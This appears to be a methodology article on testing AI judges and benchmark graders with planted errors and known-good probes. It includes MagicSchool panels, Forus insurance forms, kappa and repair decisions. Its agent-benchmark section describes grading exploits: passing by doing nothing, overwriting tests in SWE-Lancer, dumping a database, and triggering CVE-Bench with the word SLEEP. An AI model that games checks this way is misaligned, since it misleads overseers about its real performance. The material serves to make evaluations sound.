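For most of the evaluators, the team also replaced the single judge with a panel, which runs the same judge up to five times and reports a failure only if every run does. The panel stops at the first pass, so it needs little more computation than a single run on the many responses that pass. If each run has a probability p of failing a response, a panel of k runs fails it with probability p^k.

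| Chance that one run fails the response | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Panels remove nearly all the flags that come from an occasional odd verdict, and they hardly affect the detection of blatant failures. But if one run would catch a failure four times in five, a panel of five will miss it two times in three. The planted cases can't reveal this loss because they are all blatant. The system keeps a lower-priority list of cases on which the runs disagreed, but a failure that the first run misses does not appear on it.

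When the team tried panels alone on three of the critical evaluators, going from one run to three removed about 40% of the flags, as expected if the judge had a 77% chance of repeating each flag. Many of the false alarms were therefore consistent misreadings, which repetition cannot remove. Rohlfs and colleagues believe the new instructions caused most of the improvement, though they did not test the changes separately.

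Requiring a unanimous vote to flag something suits judges that flag too much. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes the opposite rule for the judges that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback, which accepted too much. Rejecting feedback when at least 4 of 14 judges objected cut the largest error to 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote. A developer therefore needs both known-bad and known-good probes before choosing a voting rule. Rohlfs and colleagues also warn that their own rule would not suit moderation that protects students in real time.

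### What the results support

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 benchmark responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that pointed to real failures | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| Planted failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

The old evaluators had already done well on their planted failures, and 13 of the 21 had caught them all. The evaluator for shallow explanations caught 96.5% of its planted failures but also flagged 55% of the benchmark responses. The one for signs of AI-style writing caught all of its planted failures and flagged 44% of the benchmark responses. Both would have scored well on a test with only known-bad probes, but together they raised 61% of the 4,002 flags.

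Precision, the share of flags that are right, also improved unevenly. Of the 43 real failures flagged after the changes, 30 came from the two evaluators that look for malformed and cut-off responses, and every flag those two raised was right. The other 19 evaluators raised 58 flags, of which only 13, or 22%, were right. All 20 flags from the evaluator that checks whether a response covers everything the user asked for were false. A flag about safety or teaching quality is therefore more likely to be wrong than the overall figure suggests.

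The two audits used different methods. People checked all 88 of the new flags, but fixed rules dismissed many of the 4,002 old ones, for instance when the judge's reasoning contradicted its verdict. Some of the dismissed flags may have been right. The team also compared versions and reported results on the same benchmark, with no separate test set, so the evaluators may do worse on new material.

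The perfect score on the planted failures has the same weakness, because the team used those cases to choose the final versions. Even if the cases had been fresh, the lower limit of the exact two-sided 95% interval for the detection rate would be 73.5% for the evaluator with 12 cases and 95.4% for the one with 79. The 78% calculated earlier for 12 cases is the one-sided bound.

### Failures that the planted cases left out

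The team discarded every borderline case, so catching all 570 doesn't show whether the evaluators can catch failures that a careful reader might debate. The 2,482 benchmark responses don't show this either, because people examined only the ones that an evaluator had flagged. After the changes, 2,410 responses had no flag, and nobody knows how many contain a failure. Even if experts read 300 of these at random and found no failures, about 1% of the 2,410, or 24 responses, could still contain one.

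The way the team produced the planted failures may have made them easier to catch. Language models wrote most of them on request, and some of the same models now serve as judges. People reviewed each case, but several AI judges also had to agree that it was a failure, and the team dropped the cases where people and judges disagreed. This filtering probably removed failures that the judges could not recognize.

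Rohlfs and colleagues argue that this overlap made no practical difference because judges from all three model families caught every planted case. They point to the failures in student safety and discrimination. Commercial models refused to write realistic examples of some of the most serious failures, so the team wrote these responses by hand, using fragments from another language model, WizardLM, and did not filter them by whether AI judges agreed. Catching these cases is good evidence for those two evaluators, but for the other 19, filtering alone could produce a perfect score. A team could measure the effect of filtering by keeping the cases that people were sure about but AI judges disputed, and reporting the detection rate on them separately.

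### A judge that changed overnight

Planted failures could not have revealed this fault, because a judge that suddenly fails almost everything still catches every planted failure. Known-good probes would have revealed it immediately. If the new judge passed only 11% of correct answers, it would pass all of five known-good probes about once in 60,000 attempts. Rerunning a fixed set of unlabelled responses would also have revealed it, because a jump in flags on unchanged responses must come from the evaluator.

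An upgrade that made the judge more lenient would be harder to notice. The pass rate might rise from 97% to 99%, which looks like good news, so nobody would investigate. The planted failures would expose the change, but only if some were subtle enough for a lenient judge to miss.

### Altered answers on insurance forms

Forus' *How we evaluate our LLM judge* describes a similar use of planted errors in health care. American insurers often require a doctor to fill out a form with detailed questions about a patient before they pay for an expensive medicine. Forus, which handles these forms, has an AI system draft the answers and an AI judge check them against the patient's records. A false alarm creates extra work and can delay the medicine, while a missed error can leave a false statement on the form.

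The judge splits each answer into claims, searches the records for evidence on each one, and classifies the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. It flags the whole answer if any claim is unsupported, so it is more likely to wrongly flag a correct answer that contains more claims. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of correct claims and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of correct answers that contain five claims.

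Forus already had a set of correct answers that several annotators had agreed on and clinical experts had reviewed. The company runs the judge on these to measure false alarms, then alters about 30% of the answers on each form and runs the judge again to measure how many of the errors it catches. Its first alterations, such as turning "yes" into "no", tested little clinical judgement. Now a language model reads the patient's history and writes wrong answers that would be plausible for that patient. Each wrong answer must make a definite claim that the records can disprove.

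In one example, the model changed a diagnosis of Crohn's disease to ulcerative colitis, another bowel disease. The judge flagged the new diagnosis, but it also flagged an unaltered answer listing the patient's symptoms, because the symptoms fit Crohn's and not ulcerative colitis. Forus counts the two kinds of flag separately. Counting the second kind as a catch would overstate how well the judge finds planted errors, and counting it as a false alarm would penalize the judge for flagging a real contradiction.

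Altering 30% of the answers may also make the errors easier to find. On a form with 20 questions, six answers would be wrong, and each could conflict with several other answers. A real form with one wrong answer would have fewer such conflicts. Forus chose 30% to include enough errors to measure detection without making the whole form look suspicious.

Forus compares its design to a randomized trial and attributes any difference between the two runs to the altered answers. But a judge can give different verdicts on the same form, so the company would need to repeat the unaltered run to measure how much of the difference is due to chance. The correct answers, which the annotators agreed on, may also differ in style from the AI-written answers the judge has to check in real work.

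Forus describes its method but gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell how well the judge performs. The company acknowledges that real mistakes are subtler than its planted ones, and it is considering modeling new planted errors on confirmed errors from daily work. Another idea is to train the model that writes the errors to find ones the judge misses. That would uncover weaknesses, but the detection rate would fall whenever the errors became harder, so Forus would also need a fixed set of errors to track the judge over time.

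### Graders that pass an agent for doing nothing

Evaluators written as ordinary code can fail much simpler tests. Agent benchmarks give AI agents tasks such as changing a flight booking, and a script usually checks the result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found faults in how seven of them graded results.

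In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, some requests are deliberately impossible. A customer may ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The grader checks whether the database ends in the correct state, which for a refusal is the state it started in, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, while an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

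The table lists this and other faults, with a probe that could have revealed each one.

| Benchmark | Fault in the grading | Effect on scores | Probe that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Passes an agent that does nothing | 38% for no work | An agent that does nothing |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | AI judge accepts an empty reply when a task has no answer | Up to 5.2 points too high, together with other faults | An empty reply |
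| SWE-Lancer, software jobs | Lets the agent overwrite the tests | Up to 100% for no work | An agent that replaces the tests |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests only one shape and memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high | Code that fails on other layouts |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Looks for page elements that websites have since changed | 28 points too low | A correct solution, rerun regularly |

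An empty answer is the easiest known-bad probe to prepare because nobody has to write it or check that an edit had the intended effect. It works on nearly every task, and deciding the correct verdict rarely requires an expert. A tester can run it on every task in a benchmark instead of a sample, so the result needs no confidence interval. If doing nothing passes 38% of the tasks, then 38% is the baseline for measuring any agent's skill on that benchmark.

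The tester still has to check the exceptions. If the task is to list the bugs in a program that has none, an empty list is correct. In the τ-bench case, the agent is right to leave the database unchanged but wrong to say nothing, because the customer never gets an answer. A better grader would also check that the agent looked up the booking and explained the refusal.

τ-bench already had a reference solution for each task, which could serve as a known-good probe. These solutions could not reveal the fault, because a grader that accepts too much accepts them as well. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks report the scores of trivial agents. τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld had not done so.

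A grader that rejects empty answers has passed only the easiest test. The next simplest probe is an answer that contains everything. An agent that printed the whole τ-bench database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, because some tasks only required the right words to appear somewhere in the reply. Other faults need a more specific probe. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, counted one kind of attack as successful if the database log contained the command SLEEP, even if the database had never carried it out. This raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. A harmless query containing the word would have exposed this fault, though an empty answer would not have.

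### What published guidance asks for

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes a three-part method for auditing AI judges that Google published in October 2026. Google advises developers to check whether a judge gives the same output similar scores on repeated runs, compare its verdicts with those of human experts, and use several judges instead of one.

To compare an evaluator with experts, Google recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which for pass/fail verdicts equals the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) that examination boards use.

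The table applies it to the refund judge and the other evaluators from the earlier example.

| Evaluator | Kappa on probes, half of them bad | Kappa on real answers, 5% of them bad |
|---|---|---|
| Refund judge | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Lenient | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Harsh | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Always "pass" | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator that passes everything gets a kappa of zero. But the refund judge's kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.43 when the mix of items changes, even though it judges the same way, so a minimum kappa means little unless the tester also fixes the mix. The two error rates are easier to interpret.

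One of the two ways Google suggests using several judges is to have each score a single criterion, and a recent experiment supports this. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges were usually more lenient about a rule when it was part of a longer list. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that a response recommending melatonin for a 10-year-old broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the same rule as part of a full set. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model they tested. A tester should therefore run probes with the complete instructions the judge will use in deployment, because the judge may miss errors that it would catch if it checked one rule at a time.

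MagicSchool also had trouble with long lists, but in the other direction. Five evaluators that checked whether responses followed all the instructions in a conversation still flagged between 2% and 21% of the benchmark despite the team's best efforts. The team left these five out of its set of 21 and plans to write a separate evaluator for each of the most important instructions.

Google also suggests running at least two models on the same output and comparing their scores. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

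*Build an expert judge*, a tutorial from Google's Chrome for Developers, has experts label 30 to 50 samples. The developer revises the judge until it meets its targets, then gives it a final test on 15 to 20 new samples. For toxic output, the target is to catch every case. The sample sizes are too small for that target. If 10% of the samples are bad, as in the tutorial's example of a lazy judge, a 20-sample test contains two bad ones on average and has a 12% chance of containing none. Catching two out of two supports a lower bound of only 22% on the detection rate. Adding 59 varied planted cases of toxic output would make the test far more informative with little extra work.

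The tutorial also suggests drawing ten random resamples from the labelled data to prove that a high score is not luck. This cannot work for a perfect score, because if the judge caught both bad samples, it also catches every copy of them in every resample, and the method shows no uncertainty.

Government guidance is more general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, presents statistical models for the uncertainty in benchmark scores, which is a separate problem from grader errors.

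*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of governments that includes the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, builds on the NIST draft. Under its guidance, testers should validate AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample and check the judges for bias. It sets no sample size or minimum level of agreement, so a tester could comply with 20 items or 2,000. A representative sample also contains few bad items when failures are rare, and the guidance has no provision for adding planted errors to make up the number.

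NAAIMES also advises testers to start with small runs and to keep the data for adjusting a test separate from the data for the final result. That advice concerns the prompts and settings for the model under test, but it also applies to a judge's instructions. Forus follows this practice with its altered answers. Testers should also keep full logs of the judge's verdicts, along with the model version, provider and settings. With these logs, a team whose pass rate drops sharply can check within minutes whether the judge changed that day.

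## What to do when an evaluator fails its probes

When an evaluator misses its pass mark, testers should first stop using its verdicts. They should then check whether the answer key is wrong and whether the evaluator received the information it needed, since either problem can cause a failure that is not the evaluator's fault. Testers should make both checks before revising the instructions, because the checks are usually faster than writing and testing new ones.

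### Withhold the verdicts

Cryptographic modules, the programs and devices that encrypt data, already follow this rule. FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, requires a module to test itself every time it starts by running its algorithms on inputs with known outputs. According to Mozilla's *VE 09*, which reproduces the requirements, a module that gets a different output must enter an error state and report the failure. It may not encrypt or release any data in that state, and its documentation must explain how to return it to normal. In Mozilla's own module, every function then returns an error except a few that close sessions or report status. The standard's successor, FIPS 140-3, also requires self-tests.

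A single wrong output in a known-answer test fails a cryptographic module, but even a good AI judge occasionally misses a probe. Its verdicts should therefore be withheld only when its score falls below the pass mark. The affected items should then show "no verdict" rather than be left blank, because a program that checks only for failures would treat a missing verdict as a pass.

Withholding a failed evaluator's verdicts matters most when another program acts on them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had language models revise their own answers after reading an AI judge's reports. Some judges lacked the material the answers had to follow, such as the user's instructions or the source text. Programs scored the results, so the judge's mistakes could not affect the scoring.

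| | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After reports from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After reports from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a report with no mistakes | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first test, reports from the judge without the material led the models to fix 90 mistakes but break 331 requirements they had already met. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the other 146 were side effects of edits elsewhere. Models that were only told to revise fixed 98 mistakes and broke 56 requirements. The damage also grew with each round. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of instructions followed fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

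Most real judges have more information than this one, which received the answer but not the task. In a more realistic version, the judge received the user's request without its rules on format and length, and the share still fell by 8 points. The evidence from the other two tests is weaker. On questions, the judge's reports did about as much harm as a bare instruction to revise, and on arithmetic the loss was within the margin of error. The instruction to revise did far more damage on arithmetic, so a team that withholds a judge's reports should also stop the automatic revision.

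### Check the key

Reviewers should judge the probes again without seeing the evaluator's verdicts or the old key. If they reread only the probes that the evaluator missed, every correction will be in its favour. When the key wrongly records a harmless edit as an error, the probe counts as a miss if the evaluator passed the edit and as a catch if it failed the edit. Reviewers will find the wrongly credited catches only if they reread catches too. They can reread a small probe family in full. For a large one, they can reread all the misses and a random sample of the catches.

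A program that supplies the answer key also needs to be probed. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used 13 hidden tests to decide whether short Python programs were correct, then compared the results with AI judges' scores. When Gozel checked the tests on 16 deliberately broken programs, they rejected 15. The one they accepted rearranged the list the user gave it. The only test for that fault used a list that was already in order, so the program left it unchanged.

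Gozel also checked each hidden test against the task description, but noticed only after the experiment had finished that two tests enforced rules the descriptions did not contain. Rescoring all 1,642 stored programs to correct for this did not change the number of wrong programs with high scores, but on one task it lowered the average share of hidden tests passed from 68% to 52% in one run. Any team that stores its items and verdicts can measure the effect of correcting a key in the same way.

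### Check what the evaluator received

The tester should then read the exact text the evaluator received for several missed probes and check whether an expert could reach the right verdict from that text alone. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, an assistant told a user that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also received the sources, it noted that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

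A more expensive judge does not make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims from 11 datasets, with and without the documents the claims were based on. The judges' balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the documents and 78% to 80% with them, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Extra material can also do harm. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the sources for a different question, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer, while the right sources reduced them to 7.5. On news summaries, a judge with the original article wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Adding a correct human-written summary raised this to 70%, probably because the judge flagged anything missing from that summary. But for questions with a single right answer, giving the judge that answer worked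 better than giving it background text. A tester should therefore provide the material that the answer was based on, and add a model answer only if there is a single right answer.

The verdicts may not reveal that evidence is missing. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that converts the records of AI agents' work into text for a judge. The conversion left out every tool call (a command an agent sends to another program), so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank. The table shows how many steps five judges flagged as wrong when they saw the record up to that step. A flag counted only if the judge gave it in two separate runs.

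| Judge | Wrong steps flagged, calls missing | Wrong steps flagged, calls restored | Correct steps flagged, calls missing | Correct steps flagged, calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
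| Qwen 3.6 27B | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

A tester with only known-bad probes would have concluded that restoring the calls made GPT-5.6 Luna slightly worse. The known-good steps show that the model had been flagging blank steps whether the action was right or wrong. Claude Opus 5 usually answered that it could not decide, but the system counted this as "no error", which hid the problem.

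The blank steps also produced a false research finding. The study tested whether judges find more errors when they can see what happened later. With the calls missing, the later context raised Opus's flags by 15 on wrong steps and by 2 on correct ones, an apparent benefit of 13. With the calls restored, the benefit was 2.

Xia and colleagues propose four obligations for any software that prepares a judge's input, each with a test. In some of the tests, a small program took the judge's place and recorded what it read.

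| Obligation | What went wrong in their system | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The required content survives conversion to text | Every tool call disappeared | Convert a step that contains only a tool call |
| The checking programs cover all their requirements | Both accepted a result that did not belong to any call | Break each requirement in turn |
| A failed check stops the later steps | The stand-in for the judge read a file from a failed run | Make a check fail, then try to continue |
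| The judge reads exactly what was last checked | The stand-in read a file that had changed after the check | Change a file between the check and the reading |

The system compared digital fingerprints of the files, but a matching fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the fingerprint. The files with blank steps all matched. Xia and colleagues added three controls and tested them on 19 planted faults. Stopping after any failed check dealt with 11, checking the files again before use dealt with 4, and requiring every result to belong to a call dealt with 3. The remaining fault was an outdated script that never ran. The researchers knew the code when they wrote these faults, so the controls may catch a smaller share elsewhere.

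The instructions can be incomplete too. An evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its grading rules do not contain, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out. In an example from *not all judges are equal the letter vs the spirit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a judge wrote that an answer discussed the wrong subject and failed to address the question, but passed it because the instructions covered only false claims on the right subject.

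### Find out whether the judge can do the task

If the key and the input are sound, the evaluator is probably at fault. An AI judge that cannot work out the right answer may also fail to recognize a wrong one, so a cheap check is to have the judge do the task itself. Gozel had two judges solve four small programming tasks three times each. The twelve calls to each judge cost about 15 pence for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

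| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging ranges of numbers, correct solutions | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reading durations from text, correct solutions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wrong programs that scored highly in range-merging runs of 96 | 90 and 93 | 4 |

The more expensive model was worse at merging ranges, both as a solver and as a judge. It gave full marks to a program that merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch, and cited the faulty line as a reason for the score. Its own solutions contained similar mistakes.

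Gozel concludes that reliability depends on the combination of judge and task, not on model size. The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. If two equally able judges had four successes between them in six attempts, chance alone would favour Haiku at least this much one time in five. Each run also used different programs, so the judges did not grade the same work. Twenty attempts at each task would have cost only about £1 with Opus and given a much clearer answer.

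The check also helps to choose a repair. Gozel had the judge solve each task before grading and accept only programs that matched its solution. On the range task, this left no wrong programs with high scores in either run, though that may have been luck, since Opus had solved the task in only one of three attempts. On the duration task, which Opus could not solve, the number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other.

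The tester could give the refund judge 20 orders and ask how much each customer should get back. If the judge often gets the amount wrong, better grading instructions are unlikely to help, and the developer should try another model or calculate the refund with a script.

### Choose a repair by its measured effect

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compares several repairs on 1,753 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Each question had four responses, only one of them right. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10 and was correct only if it scored the right response above the other three. Costs are relative to one run of GPT-5.4.

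| Judge and repair | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one run | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| With a one-sentence criterion for the type of question | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Average of eight runs | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight runs and a worked example | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Eight runs and the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs and the criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight runs and the criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

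A clearer criterion is the first repair to try, because it takes almost no effort. Worked examples, which were responses that already had a score, added one or two points with a single run but almost nothing with eight. Small models gained the most from repeated runs, and Haiku did better than the full-size models from both companies. The first three runs produced about 70% of the gain from eight.

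Part of the large gain from repetition arises because the benchmark counts ties as wrong. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the questions in a single run, but on only 4.5% when eight runs were averaged. If half of the ties had counted as correct, accuracy would have been about 82% for one run and 84% for eight, and the criterion alone would have reached 83%. A judge that only passes or fails answers has no ties to break, so repeated runs may help it much less than the table suggests.

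A tester can run the missed probes several times to see whether repetition could help. If the judge catches an error in most runs, a majority vote will usually catch it. If the judge never catches the error, more runs will not help, just as MagicSchool's panels could not remove consistent misreadings.

A repair can raise an evaluator's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on one kind of item. The criterion for mathematics was to focus on valid reasoning and a correct final answer. With eight runs, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 75% to 79% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89% to 75%. Sonnet's overall accuracy still rose slightly, so the loss is visible only when accuracy is reported separately for each kind of item.

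Kumar and colleagues tested two other changes to judges' instructions. Requiring one judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer and lowered detection by only half a point. Asking another judge to restate the source before grading summaries lowered its accuracy from 70% to 67%, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

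### Retest with fresh probes

The final test of a repaired evaluator needs new probes and counts as another attempt. The new set should cover every probe family, including those the evaluator passed before, and contain enough known-good probes to show whether the repair made it harsher.

Better agreement with human labels cannot replace this test. Chen and colleagues argue that a repair that raises agreement has no predictable effect on how often a judge notices damaging edits. They also prove that one judge can look better than another at the default cutoffs but be worse whenever the two have the same false-alarm rate on neutral edits. When a judge gives numerical scores, testers should therefore choose cutoffs that give the old and new versions the same false-alarm rate before comparing their detection rates.

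A passed retest covers only the combination of model, instructions and input format that was tested, so a change to any of them calls for a new test. Xia and colleagues found that changing only the input format, by restoring the tool calls, changed every judge's results. FIPS 140-2 requires modules to run their self-tests automatically at every start, so that no operator has to remember to run them. A team can likewise have its software run a small fixed set of probes every day and withhold the evaluator's verdicts if the results change. The team can then run the full test with fresh probes.

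The material being graded also changes. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* calls it an error to treat a one-time certification as permanent and recommends checking a judge against new human verdicts on the current submissions in every evaluation cycle.

The team must also review the results it has already issued. Passes are suspect if the evaluator missed errors, failures are suspect if it raised false alarms, and both are suspect if its input was incomplete. The team can run the repaired evaluator on the stored items and have people check the verdicts that change, along with a random sample of those that don't. It should then correct any report or decision that relied on the old verdicts.

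### If the repair is not enough

An evaluator that still fails may be useful for part of the work. The choice depends on where its errors fall.

| Pattern of failure | Choice |
|---|---|
| It fails one probe family and passes the others | Use it only for the kinds of error that it catches |
| Its errors are concentrated in items that a program can recognize | Send those items to people |
| Its errors occur everywhere, but its error rates are stable and users need only a total | Correct the total |
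| It fails good and bad items about equally often, or it misses errors that nobody can afford to miss | Reject it |

Narrowing the evaluator's scope works only if everyone who sees its verdicts knows the limits. An evaluator approved only to check for factual errors should report "no factual error found" rather than "pass", which readers will take to mean the whole answer is sound. Someone also has to take over the checks it no longer makes.

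Sending doubtful items to people requires a good way of finding them. Lail and Markham found that variation in a judge's scores across repeated runs is only a weak sign of error. When one correct and one incorrect judgement are picked at random, the incorrect one has the more variable scores only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Visible features of the item, such as its length or type, may work better if the probes show that errors are concentrated in certain kinds of items.

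Correcting an evaluator's total for its error rates helps a developer who wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are bad, but it doesn't help a customer who received a bad answer. The error rates should come from real items rather than planted ones.

Rejecting the evaluator is the right choice when its detection rate is close to its false-alarm rate, because its verdicts contain too little information for a correction to help. It is also right when a single miss could cause serious harm and people cannot check the items. If the verdicts on the same probes keep changing from week to week, a measured error rate will not stay valid for long, and the team needs a more stable evaluator.

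### A worked decision

Suppose a new version of the refund judge catches 58 of 60 planted factual errors, such as wrong deadlines, but only 9 of 20 omissions, such as a missing restocking fee. To pass, the judge needs a lower bound of at least 85% on its detection rate for each family. The bound is 90% for factual errors and 26% for omissions, so the judge fails. Its combined score of 67 out of 80, or 84%, would have hidden the difference. With only 20 omissions, a single miss would have been enough to fail the judge, but 11 misses are too many to attribute to sampling error.

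The team withholds the judge's verdicts, turns off the program that rewrites rejected answers and has staff check the answers for now. Two reviewers then reread all 20 omissions without seeing the verdicts. In one, the missing fee did not apply to the customer's order, so the shortened answer was still correct and the judge was right to pass it. The judge therefore caught 9 of the 19 remaining omissions.

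According to the logs, the judge received the policy and the chatbot's answer, but not the customer's order. In four of the ten remaining misses, it was impossible to tell from that text whether the missing condition applied. With the order added, the judge catches three of these four, for a total of 12 out of 19.

Next, the team asks the judge to list what a complete answer to each of 20 real questions must contain. Its list matches the experts' list for 18 of them, so it seems able to do the task. But its instructions cover only false statements, so the team adds a sentence telling it to fail any answer that leaves out a fee, deadline or condition that applies to the order. The judge now catches 17 of the 19 old omissions, but the team cannot count this as a pass because it used those probes to guide the repair.

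For the retest, the team prepares 60 new factual errors, 60 new omissions and 93 known-good answers. The evaluator passes if it misses no more than four factual errors and four omissions, which keeps the lower bound on each detection rate at 85%, and raises no more than one false alarm, which keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%.

| Fresh probes | Errors allowed | Errors made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
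| 60 factual errors | 4 | 3 | Pass |
| 60 omissions | 4 | 11 | Fail |
| 93 known-good answers | 1 | 1 | Pass |

The judge has improved at finding omissions but still misses too many. The team could revise it again, but that would take another set of fresh probes. Rejecting it would waste a good detector of factual errors. Adjusting the total to account for missed omissions would not help customers who were never told about a fee. The team therefore approves the judge for factual errors only and changes its "pass" label to "no factual error found".

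Staff take over the check for omissions. Nine of the 11 misses involved orders with more than one special condition. A program can identify these orders from the order record, and they make up only 12% of all orders, so staff read every answer about them. Staff also read a random sample of the other answers, because 11 misses are too few to show that those answers are safe.

The old version of the judge had graded 4,000 answers before the test. If 5% of those answers had omissions and the judge caught 45% of them, as it did with the planted omissions, it passed about 110 incomplete answers. The team runs the new version on all 4,000, because the missing order records could also have affected the verdicts on factual errors. Staff check every verdict that changes and read all the stored answers about orders with several conditions. They also contact customers who paid a fee that the chatbot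 had not mentioned. The judge keeps its limited approval until the shop changes its model, its instructions or the format of the order records.
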